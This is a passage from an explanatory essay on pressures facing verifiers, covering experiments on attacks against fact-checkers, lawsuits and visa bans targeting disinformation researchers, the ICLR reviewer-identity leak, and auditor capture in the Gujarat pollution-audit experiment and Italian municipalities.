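Participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a greater increase. In the smaller sample, the average among Trump supporters was 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it. Each of Manafort's two replies raised the average again, to 3.62 and 3.65, undoing a little over a third of the correction. The larger sample shows a similar pattern. Part of the gap between the attacked and unattacked fact-check could be chance, because the standard errors on these effects run from 0.14 to 0.2 points. But supporters who saw an attacked fact-check still gave clearly lower ratings than those who saw no fact-check.

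When the article contained a fact-check, Trump supporters moved towards the official figure but rated the article as less fair. In the smaller sample, they also placed less trust in federal crime statistics, whether or not Manafort had replied.

Other research also suggests that people use verdicts from checkers they distrust. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. The labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among people with little trust in fact-checkers, as the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reports in *Fact-checking works*. The effect on distrustful people was therefore about half the average. But they already distrusted fact-checkers when the experiments began, and someone who has just lost trust after a smear campaign might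 react differently.

Reputation itself seems easier to damage. *New study shows local news is vulnerable to partisan attacks* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Archer and Peterson with 3,653 Americans. Some read an invented press release in which a real Republican politician accused a local newspaper of bias. That single attack lowered the newspaper's rating among Republicans by 16 points out of 100. It did less damage among people who knew the newspaper well. The attack also slightly reduced support for the politician, but only among Democrats and independents.

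Repeated attacks may eventually stop having any further effect. PsyPost's *Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media, Congress and the courts often backfired* describes an experiment in which seeing such tweets did not further weaken Republicans' commitment to democratic norms. The researchers thought Trump's attacks had already had their effect by 2019. Democrats who saw the tweets became more committed to those norms.

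Researchers have studied a related tactic more closely, in which a politician dismisses a true report as fake. The benefit to the politician is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments in which over 15,000 Americans learned of a real scandal and most then read an invented response from the politician. When the scandal was presented as text, politicians who called it misinformation got 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations more support than those who stayed silent, a small to medium effect. In one experiment, the share of participants who believed the politician had made an offensive remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question about belief, found no clear change. The tactic mostly failed against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media.

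Video may no longer offer that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students in Germany, genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 after a false claim that the video was a deepfake, and at 3.0 after an apology. The false claim also made viewers more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Because an apology admits the drunkenness, the comparison probably exaggerates how much a politician gains by lying instead of keeping quiet. The claim again had no effect on trust in the media. Hameleers and Marquart, in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, similarly found that false accusations lowered the credibility of a genuine political video but left policy preferences unchanged.

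These experiments suggest that a single accusation can damage both the credibility of a finding and the reputation of its source. It is plausible that readers would then distrust later verdicts too, but none of the experiments tested the same readers on a later verdict.

### The critics' case

Some of the distrust may be deserved. The hardest criticism to answer is about how fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Suppose two parties each make 100 false claims in a year, and a fact-checker examines 40 from one and 20 from the other and rates all 60 correctly. Readers will see twice as many false claims from one party although both made the same number, and an audit of the verdicts would find no errors.

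Fact-checkers do seem to look for suspicious claims. Nyhan and colleagues cite a count in which PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* Fact Checker agreed that more than 60% of the claims they had both rated were mostly or totally false. Looking for likely falsehoods is a sensible use of limited time, but it means nobody should use the totals to compare the honesty of parties.

Verdicts can be disputed even when the figures are right. Trump's convention speech described an "epidemic" of violent crime but, as the same researchers concede, did not directly state that crime had increased. The fact-check addressed an inference listeners might draw. Homicides did rise in 2015, though they stayed far below their 1991 level. A Trump supporter could therefore accept every number in the fact-check and still feel it missed the point.

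Critics also object to who the fact-checkers are. Dawson and colleagues note that people who work in science and mainstream media tend to lean left. The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) describes fact-checkers as close to elite journalism schools and dominant newspapers. It also cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 70% of US Republicans called fact-checkers biased. The survey is evidence about their reputation but doesn't show whether they are biased.

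Critics can point to the fact-checkers' dependence on Meta and also to the governments that pay for some of their work. DW is Germany's publicly funded foreign broadcaster and EDMO receives EU money, so a Russian reader could fairly ask why anyone should trust what they say about a rival with Kremlin backing.

Meta adopted part of this case when it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, argued that their biases had affected what they chose to check and how, and that they had checked too much legitimate political speech. He concluded that a programme meant to inform had too often become a tool for censorship, because Meta attached warning labels to the posts and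 showed them to fewer people.

The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post, and that Meta had written the rules and decided what happened to the posts they rated. Meta had required its partners to hold IFCN certification, which includes a commitment to nonpartisanship. One of those partners was the conservative site The Dispatch. Its editor, Steve Hayes, promised to carry on without Meta because "the truth matters", according to Duke Reporters' Lab.

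This is a good answer to the charge of censorship but barely addresses the complaint about selection. Zuckerberg and Kaplan did not name any verdict that was wrong. Lost trust doesn't prove bias, either. Experiments described in PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* found that people distrust journalists more for correcting a false claim than for confirming a true one, so even a perfectly fair fact-checker would lose some trust by doing the job.

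### Telling criticism from an attack

Three questions help to separate the two:

1. Does the complaint name errors that a correction would answer?
2. Would the critic accept the same method when it favours their own side?
3. Does the critic want better checking, or none?

DW's examination of the GFCN counts mostly as criticism. A GFCN article had cited the 2024 Eurobarometer survey as showing that only 14% of Romanians backed the EU's actions on Ukraine. DW checked the survey and found much higher support, an error the GFCN could quickly fix. DW also applied the same standard to itself, at least in a small way, by publishing a correction after getting ANO Dialog's name wrong in the same piece. It called for better checking, with public data and repeatable methods. But DW also quoted a GFCN contributor's offensive post about Germany, which has little bearing on whether the network's fact-checks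 are accurate.

Manafort's reply to the fact-check of Trump's speech fails all three questions. He suggested that the FBI was untrustworthy because it had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton over her emails, an objection that could not be resolved by correcting the crime figures. When the FBI resumed looking into the emails that October, Trump praised it, so the campaign's objection seems to have depended on whom the FBI was helping. Manafort also offered no better way to count crimes.

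Meta falls somewhere in between. It described a pattern without giving examples, which makes its complaint hard to answer. But it proposed a replacement, a system of user-written notes similar to Community Notes on X.

The test has weak spots. A careful attacker can pass the first question by collecting genuine mistakes. The second question then matters more, because such an attacker rarely collects their own side's mistakes. An honest critic of selection bias may be unable to point to any one wrong verdict. It seems fair to let that critic pass if they can describe what evidence would change their mind.

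### Methods, corrections and accreditation as defences

Fact-checkers who publish their reasoning give honest critics something specific to dispute, and they may gain a little trust. In an experiment reported in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.59 for an expert warning without an explanation, 0.57 for the same kind of warning from other users, and 0.63 for a user-written note with an explanation. Adding an explanation made more difference than whether the warning came from experts or users. The result gives only modest support to Meta's replacement of fact-checkers with user-written notes, since an expert's note with an explanation might have done as well or better.

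How a fact-check presents its reasoning may also affect what readers think of fact-checkers. The study *Beyond Belief Correction* tested a "truth sandwich", which puts accurate information before and after the false claim, on 752 Dutch participants. The format improved their view of fact-checkers' intentions but did not correct the false belief.

Correction policies keep the record accurate, but they may do less to protect trust. In all three experiments by Dawson and colleagues, the source that made the error later withdrew or reversed its statement, and people still trusted it less. No group read about a source that refused to correct itself, so refusing might have reduced trust even more. A public record of corrections also helps on the second question of the test, because it shows that the fact-checker applies its rules to itself.

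Accreditation helps people who have never heard of a particular fact-checker, as long as they trust the accreditor. The IFCN has 179 active members, according to McManagan's *The 'fact check' network waging a war on truth*. An adversary can weaken all of them at once by discrediting the IFCN, or found a lookalike that hands out rival credentials. Accreditation also did not protect Meta's American partners, because Meta had insisted on it and still called them biased.

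Answering attacks openly may help more than the traditional policy of ignoring them. Researchers at Louisiana State University found that fact-checking raised trust in mainstream news only when journalists also defended their profession, according to ScienceBlog's *Journalists can restore media trust*.

These measures address the complaint about selection only if fact-checkers also publish how they choose their claims. A desk could, for example, draw some claims at random from each party's most widely shared statements and report every result, including the claims that turned out to be true. That would take time the desk might have spent on more harmful falsehoods, but it would also produce more verdicts in favor of a suspicious reader's own side, which even she has reason to believe.

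## Harassment, lawsuits, visa bans and withdrawn funding

Fact-checkers may keep their readers' trust and still check less because the work has become too expensive or frightening. Suppose a fact-checking desk has $400,000 a year and spends about $1,000 on each fact-check, so it publishes 400. A businessman sues over one of them. The desk wins, but it spends $200,000 on lawyers and can afford only 200 fact-checks that year.

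The prospect of another lawsuit can do more damage than the cost of the last one. If one in 100 fact-checks of this businessman leads to a $200,000 legal bill, each carries an expected legal cost of $2,000 on top of the $1,000 for the work. For the same money, the desk could check three claims by people who never sue. An editor trying to correct as many falsehoods as possible would therefore leave the businessman alone. The fact-checks the desk still publishes are as accurate as before, and readers have no way to notice the ones it didn't write.

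Few fact-checkers could afford a bill like that. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026, and 74.5% of them reported a 2025 budget under $500,000. About one in seven reported less than $20,000.

### What fact-checkers reported for 2025

The survey reached more than three quarters of the network's members. Their answers show some kinds of pressure easing while others grew:

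| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faced harassment or threats | 78% | 65% |
| Faced legal action over their journalism | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Faced government pressure or interference | not asked | 29.2% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |

The fall in harassment may be good news, but it could also have happened because fact-checkers dropped the subjects that attract threats, or because the worst-hit organisations closed and so never filled in the survey. Nearly a quarter of organisations said threats had become more frequent, and 17.1% said harassment had forced them to change how they worked, for instance by altering bylines or pausing coverage.

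The rise in lawsuits is small. In 2025, 28 of 137 organisations (20.4%) faced lawsuits, compared with about 22 at the previous year's rate, and a few politicians suing could account for the difference. The figure for government pressure has no earlier one to compare with, but it includes some extreme cases. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) describes how Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, had to leave her family and the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over her reporting on a 1982 airport bombing.

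Money was by far the most common problem, with 89.1% of organisations naming it among their biggest challenges. TikTok's share of their revenue fell from 11.9% to 5.1%, and Meta's share also fell. More than half of the organisations got at least half of their income from a single source. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. Ryan counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped in 2025 and only 10 that started, though 437 were still active in June 2026.

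By then, The Dispatch, the conservative site that had promised to carry on without Meta, had published only one piece in its fact-check section since October. Its editor, Steve Hayes, told Ryan that fact-checks had appeared within other articles and that he hoped to restart the section soon. Ryan reports no lawsuit or threat that made The Dispatch stop.

The IFCN could not explain why coverage shrank in every topic, but the pattern weakly suggests that short-staffed desks gave up secondary subjects. If fear were the main cause, coverage should have fallen most in subjects where powerful people are most likely to retaliate. But the share of organisations checking elections and political claims fell by only 8 points, from 95.6% to 87.6%, while the share checking historical claims fell by almost 20, from 59.9% to 40.1%. The share that concentrate on politics rose from 11% to 19%. The categories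 are too broad to rule out fear, though, because a desk that stops checking one litigious minister still counts as covering politics.

### A lawsuit the researchers won

The American case *Hines v. Stamos* shows how much a defendant can lose before winning. America First Legal, a group founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, filed the suit in a federal court in Louisiana on 2 May 2023. Its clients were Jill Hines, co-director of Health Freedom Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, according to America First Legal's *VICTORY*. The defendants included Stanford University, two researchers at its Internet Observatory, Alex Stamos and Renée DiResta, and several of their partners elsewhere.

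The defendants had worked on two projects, one on rumours in the 2020 election and one on rumours about Covid vaccines. In the election project, analysts opened a file on each rumour and sometimes sent it to a social media company if a post seemed to break the company's rules. DiResta (2026) writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the companies took no action about two thirds of the time. Hines and Hoft claimed that the researchers had conspired with the federal government to censor them.

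People can object to this kind of work without believing in a conspiracy. A university that reports lawful posts to a company with the power to remove them is doing more than publishing its findings, and whether it should do so is open to fair debate. But to pursue their case in court, the plaintiffs had to show standing, which means an injury they could trace to something the defendants did.

In December 2024 Judge Terry Doughty let the plaintiffs demand documents and testimony from the defendants, which gave them a good opportunity to find evidence for their claims. According to DiResta, the search turned up one file that mentioned Hines's pages, and the analyst who reviewed it had marked it as out of scope. Nineteen files contained material from The Gateway Pundit. The researchers had passed some of those on, but in one instance Facebook had labelled the post hours earlier.

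Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 for lack of standing and jurisdiction. He wrote that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar" in Hines's case (quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, 2026). He also agreed with the defendants that the search had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for claiming they had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. A dismissal on these grounds doesn't settle whether the projects were a good idea, but it carries more weight than an early dismissal would have, because the plaintiffs had been through the defendants' files. Goldman reports in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)* that the Stanford defendants also won a second suit, *Dressen v. Flaherty*, for much the same reason.

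By then the Stanford Internet Observatory had been gone for about two years. A House subcommittee had also subpoenaed it, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. That inquiry, the demands for documents and the private lawsuits led the observatory to lose its funding and leadership and wind down, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a later case.

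DiResta, who lost her job, writes that Stanford spent millions on the legal fight. She is hardly a neutral witness, and nobody has separated the effect of the lawsuit from that of the subpoenas and political pressure. But if Stanford could pay its lawyers for three years, a shortage of money for legal defence can't have closed the observatory. DiResta says it closed because the university was willing to fight in court but not in public.

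The lawsuit also made it harder for the researchers to defend their reputations. In July 2023, in a separate case about the government's contacts with social media companies, Judge Doughty attributed to DiResta a statement that she says she never made. She wanted to correct him publicly but didn't, because he was also the judge in her own case. A threatening news cycle followed. Suing verifiers can therefore help discredit them, because good legal advice is often to keep quiet.

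DiResta believes the suit was meant to make the work expensive and frightening. America First Legal said it was confident the documents would prove active censorship, and it may have been sincere. Whatever the motive, a young researcher who takes up this work can expect years of litigation, even if they are in the right.

### Visa bans and the charge of censorship

Unlike a lawsuit, which mostly threatens an institution's money, a visa ban threatens a particular person's home and job. In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions for foreign officials "responsible for censorship of protected expression in the United States". In an internal memo, the State Department said the policy was meant to secure Americans' right to constitutionally protected speech. Most of the memo's examples were uses of state power, such as threatening to arrest people for what they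 do on American platforms, fining those platforms or detaining their employees. The department first used the policy that July, against a Brazilian supreme court justice and several of his colleagues and relatives.

In December the State Department turned its attention to people who study and moderate online content. A cable told consular officers to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreigners. If the officers found work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety" (protecting a platform's users), they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The press reported the cable and the government acknowledged it, but the department never released it.

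On 23 December Rubio barred from the United States five people who, he said, had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress" American viewpoints. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the other four worked for nonprofits. Imran Ahmed, who was living in the United States as a permanent resident, heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents hate and disinformation on the platforms. Clare Melford leads the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites by their risk of carrying disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work at HateAid, a German group that helps people who suffer abuse online. Rubio told others in the field to "reverse course", and his department said it was ready to extend the list.

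The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued on 9 March 2026. Ahmed and Melford both lead member organisations. By then, some members who were not citizens had refused to put their names to the coalition's report on the state of their field. Others had asked it to remove their names from its website, or had stayed away from its 2025 summit in Berlin in case the United States would not let them back in. At the events that went ahead, many stopped signing in or writing down what they had discussed. The coalition suspended its American events and split its next summit in two so that nobody would have to cross a border, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. It also shelved workshops on getting access to data.

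The fear is understandable even if the odds of punishment are low. The department had acted against the leaders of two of the roughly 500 members, or 0.4%. Suppose a researcher would need $500,000 to make up for losing a career and a home in America. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of $2,000, which is probably more than most people would pay to attend a conference or see their name on a report. A few punishments can therefore change the behaviour of hundreds of people, at almost no cost to the government.

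These accounts come from the coalition and its members, who needed to show harm in order to sue, and they don't show how many studies were abandoned. The government dismissed them as unfounded anxiety and voluntary choices. Its lawyers said the policy targeted people who helped foreign governments censor Americans. They told the court that someone who merely argued for content moderation and had no ties to those governments "has nothing to fear from this policy". Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reports that the government also asked the judge to throw out the suit, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury.

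Chief Judge James Boasberg accepted part of the government's case. He wrote that a foreign official who forces an American company to suppress lawful American speech is a legitimate target, and that the examples in the original memo largely fit that description. The concern has some basis, since European regulators fined X about $140 million in December 2025, although for breaking transparency rules. But the government could not connect the researchers and nonprofit leaders it had punished to any use of foreign state power. When Boasberg pressed the government's lawyer on this, the lawyer said it would not be fair to judge the policy by those five cases.

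On 14 July 2026 Boasberg found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, because it burdened people who wanted more moderation and left alone those who wanted less. He suspended it for everyone, including people outside the coalition, while the case continues. The suspension leaves open whether the government may keep out or deport any of the five, and officials can still act against a researcher on unrelated grounds. Boasberg also refused to bar the government from retaliating against the coalition's members or using information from the case against them, as the coalition had asked, because he thought the remaining danger was too hypothetical with the policy suspended.

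The two sides then argued for months about exactly what the judge had suspended. On 4 November the court confirmed, at the coalition's request, that the suspension also covers "paragraph 8". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, lists the filings on its page for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, but the page does not describe that provision. It also shows no appeal. One member told the court that they would be much more likely to associate with the coalition in public again if the policy ended, but a temporary suspension may not be enough for someone deciding whether to build a career in the country.

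### Unmasking reviewers at an AI conference

Peer reviewers, unlike fact-checkers, are normally protected by anonymity from the people they judge. In November 2025 thousands of them lost that protection at once. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, runs its peer review on a website called OpenReview. Anonymous reviewers score each paper, the authors respond during a discussion period, and an "area chair" then weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends a decision.

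At 10:09 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 November, ICLR's organisers learned of a bug that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (ICLR, 2025). OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. An hour later, the organisers discovered that a dataset covering over 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference, was already circulating. By 5:30 the next morning, they had found public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes, and there were signs that some authors and reviewers were trying to collude.

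Each part of the organisers' response removed something an attacker stood to gain. They froze the reviews on the first afternoon, so reviewers had no score changes to sell and could truthfully tell anyone threatening them that they were unable to change a score.

OpenReview then restored all reviews and scores to their state at the start of the discussion period, finishing by the evening of 28 November. The freeze could not undo changes that someone had already bought or extorted, and the organisers had no reliable way of finding them all, but rolling back every score removed them. The flaw had existed for three weeks before the mass download, according to a later ICLR retrospective, and people may have been exploiting it since 11 November.

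By 11 that night, 37 hours after the first warning, every paper also had a new area chair, so the leaked list no longer identified the people whose judgement would count most. The organisers later rejected the papers of ICLR members who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and banned those members.

Some of the harm fell on honest authors. For example, a researcher who had spent two weeks running extra experiments and had persuaded two sceptical reviewers to raise their scores from 4 to 6 would have seen both scores return to 4. The new area chair could read the exchange but had to guess where the discussion would have ended, and undecided reviewers could no longer ask questions. Area chairs also had more work, so the organisers gave them until 6 January and let them consult one another on difficult papers.

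Starting again with new reviewers would have given authors a full discussion, but the organisers rejected this option because it would have required an unreasonable amount of reviewing and disrupted other conferences. That seems right, given that the decisions rested on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. Reviewers' opinions predicted which papers were accepted about as well as in earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that their approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but an average can't show whether the researcher with the extra experiments got a fair decision.

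The rollback protected the decisions much more than it protected the reviewers. Anyone who had learned a reviewer's name still knew it, and an author who later sits on a hiring committee may remember who recommended rejection. The rollback also did nothing to thwart people who only wanted to cause trouble. Some of the harassment came from outsiders with no paper at stake, and they could regard a frozen conference as a success.

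### Protecting the people who check

Anonymity protects well against harassment and retaliation while it lasts. At ICLR it depended on a single website, so one bug could expose reviewers across nearly half of the conference. A breach would expose less if the system stored names separately from reviews, or deleted the names once nobody needed them. But investigators would then find it harder to catch reviewers who collude, because they need to know who wrote what.

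Fact-checkers can hide their names from readers more easily than they can hide their employer, so removing bylines would leave much of the harassment in place. Among organisations that faced harassment, 80.2% said it was aimed at individual staff and 79.1% said it was aimed at the organisation itself. Readers also can't check an unnamed author for conflicts of interest. A reasonable compromise is for the organisation to take public responsibility for the work and disclose its funding and methods, while keeping the author's name private. That would do little to protect noncitizens if the government can get the name from a visa application.

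If a legal defence fund pays the $200,000 cost described at the start of this section, the desk that won its case can still publish 400 fact-checks, and the next businessman has less reason to sue. The IFCN ran such a fund in 2025, and 58.4% of the organisations in its survey offered legal help to staff who faced harassment. But these funds don't give back the time that people spend searching old emails and preparing testimony, and Stanford's researchers lost their programme despite having an unusually rich defender.

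Insurance spreads the cost of legal defence over many organisations, most of which won't be sued in a given year. If one in five faces a lawsuit, roughly the rate in the survey, and an average defence costs $50,000, a pool of 100 organisations would need $1 million a year, or $10,000 from each. An organisation with a budget of $400,000 could afford that, but larger members or a donor would have to subsidise one with a budget of $20,000.

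An insurer may also raise the premium after a lawsuit that the fact-checker won, so a wealthy plaintiff can cost the fact-checker money even by losing. Some policies give the insurer a say in whether to settle, and the cheapest settlement could involve withdrawing a correct verdict. Fact-checkers would have good reason to insist on making that decision themselves, even if the policy costs more. Ordinary insurance could not make up for deportation or replace a funder who has left.

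If five newsrooms publish a fact-check together, scaring one into removing it still leaves four copies online. Fact-checkers already work together often. The share of organisations that collaborate at least monthly rose from 35.3% to 58.4% in 2025, and 81% worked with other fact-checkers.

Working together can also make researchers easier to attack. The researchers in *Hines v. Stamos* had formed a partnership, which let the plaintiffs sue a university, a private firm and several individuals in one lawsuit under a single theory. Under the visa policy, belonging to a group became a risk in itself, so people asked the coalition to take down their names.

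Partners who face different risks can help one another by leaving the public part to whoever has least to fear. A citizen can present findings at a conference that a colleague on a visa would rather avoid, if the citizen knows the work well enough to answer for it. Similarly, the Poynter Institute, the American nonprofit that runs the IFCN, has no visa at risk and filed a brief supporting the coalition in the visa case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, according to Hefter and Ligon (2026).

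## Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An auditor may go easy on a client to keep its business, without being bribed, threatened or asked to lie. Suppose an auditor inspects ten factories a year for $500 each, and four of them exceed their pollution limits. If the auditor reports all four, those factories can hire a more lenient auditor next year, and the first auditor would lose $2,000 of its $5,000 income. The lenient auditor gains that income and a reputation that attracts other factories over their limits. It can also charge less by making up readings instead of paying to measure pollution. After a few years, the strict auditors have either become lenient or lost much of their business.

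This works because the factory chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different one next time. Taking away only one of those powers may not achieve much. If a public fund paid the fees but factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still get the work.

Economists developed the idea of capture mainly to explain government regulators. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, because they care about those rules more than anyone else does. Suppose a rule saves ten companies $1 million each and costs ten million people $2 each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but a company will hire lobbyists to protect $1 million, while hardly anyone will fight the rule to save $2. Jean Tirole's 1986 work on collusion adds an inspector between the regulator and the company. If an honest report would cost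 a factory $100,000, the factory gains by offering the inspector any smaller amount to suppress it, so the regulator has to make honest reporting worth more to the inspector than the bribe.

Verifiers may depend on more than fees. An analyst who needs access to a company's unpublished accounts may soften a report to keep it. An official may hope for a job in the industry, or for reappointment by the mayor whose accounts she audits. Capture can also be ideological and involve no reward. An inspector who trained with a factory's engineers and has worked among them for years may come to share their view that the limits she enforces are too strict. She would sincerely deny any bias, and paying her from a central fund would not remove it.

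### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

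*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different arrangement that the researchers tested with the board in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a treatment group. The control plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers chose auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.

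Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at plants in the treatment group, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not when one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

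Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. About 56% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant. The auditors had therefore falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant, which is roughly two thirds of the 44% that broke the limits.

The auditors hid violations by reporting readings below the limit. For airborne dust, most fell between 75% and 100% of it, low enough to keep a plant out of trouble but not so low as to look odd.

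| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The treatment cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The surplus of dust readings just under the limit shows that some false reporting continued.

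The new terms seem to have changed how auditors behaved. Of the 34 audit firms working in 2010, 15 had plants in both the treatment and control groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at their treatment plants than at their control plants. Replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain a difference within the same firms. If more honest firms had volunteered for the treatment group, or the extra income had let firms buy better equipment, those firms should have reported accurately at all their plants. Comparing these firms' readings with backchecks, which exist for far fewer plants, gives weaker evidence, because the difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

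Plants also polluted less once the board could expect accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board. It used its toughest measures, closure warnings and cutting off utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% where it exceeded the limit tenfold. The average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

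The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treatment plant got all four. Reported pollution at treatment plants fell throughout the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that improving on it proved little, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. The first objection is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere, since a system with few false reports has less to gain. But the old system was ordinary in that the client hired the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently.

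### When honesty pays

Suppose a false report gains an auditor b, the chance of detection is p, and an auditor who gets caught loses L. An auditor who cares only about money will report truthfully if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × L ≥ b

If an auditor who cheats has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least five times the gain to deter cheating. In Gujarat, travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees per audit, so an auditor would profit from skipping all of it unless getting caught cost at least 130,000. That is less than three audit fees, but an auditor who loses future work loses only the profit on it, which was about 5,000 rupees for a textile plant. The auditor would have to lose 26 such audits to lose 130,000 rupees, and the rules allowed a team no more than 15 a year.

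The formula helps to explain why each part of the package depended on the others. Random assignment lowered b, because a lenient auditor could no longer expect the plant's business next year. Backchecks raised p. Higher fees and the accuracy bonus raised L by giving auditors more to lose. Under the old system p was close to zero, so the threat of decertification did little to deter auditors. If the chance of detection is one in a thousand, the penalty has to be a thousand times the gain to deter them. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor nobody checks can take the money and stay lenient.

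The risk of getting caught grows with each false reading, so an auditor who fabricates routinely will almost certainly get caught. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance of at least one backcheck among n false readings is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three false readings and 89% for ten.

That may still not be enough to stop it, because an auditor can be decertified only once, however many false readings it gives. Ten false readings earn the auditor 10b and carry an 89% chance of losing L, so L must be more than 11 times b to deter them, compared with five times b for a single false reading. Penalties that grow with the number of false readings avoid this problem.

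The chance of detection is also lower than the backcheck rate, because pollution varies from day to day and a plant may have been cleaner when the auditor came than it was ten days later. If a backcheck exposes a false reading only half the time, p falls to 0.1 and the loss must be ten times the gain. The chance of catching an auditor who files three false readings drops from 49% to 27%. Comparing an auditor's average with the average of the backchecks, as the bonus scheme did, is fairer than punishing a single mismatch, but a few false readings can then go unnoticed among many honest ones.

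### Later reforms in India and Italy

Gujarat adopted much of the tested package in January 2015. The new scheme assigns auditors at random, fixes their fees in advance and has academic experts recheck their work, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Neither account lists the accuracy bonus as part of the new scheme. Adopting the rules also doesn't prove that the auditors' reports have stayed honest. During the experiment, Duflo and colleagues worried that the people rechecking audits might in time collude with the auditors.

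India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and let project owners assign work to auditors. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) describes that work as a way for industries to check their own compliance. Such work is harmless as long as officials don't treat the resulting reports as independent.

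The closest thing to a large-scale replication comes from Italian municipalities, which need professional auditors to approve their accounts. Mayors could choose these auditors until a reform in 2011. Between 2012 and 2015, as each existing term ended, the government began selecting auditors by lottery instead. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had already switched with those that had not yet done so.

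Before the reform, 57% of auditors won a second term and 31% lived in the municipality they audited. Afterwards, both figures were around 1% or less. The share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Municipalities did this without cutting spending, by collecting over 20% more property tax, apparently from people who had been avoiding it.

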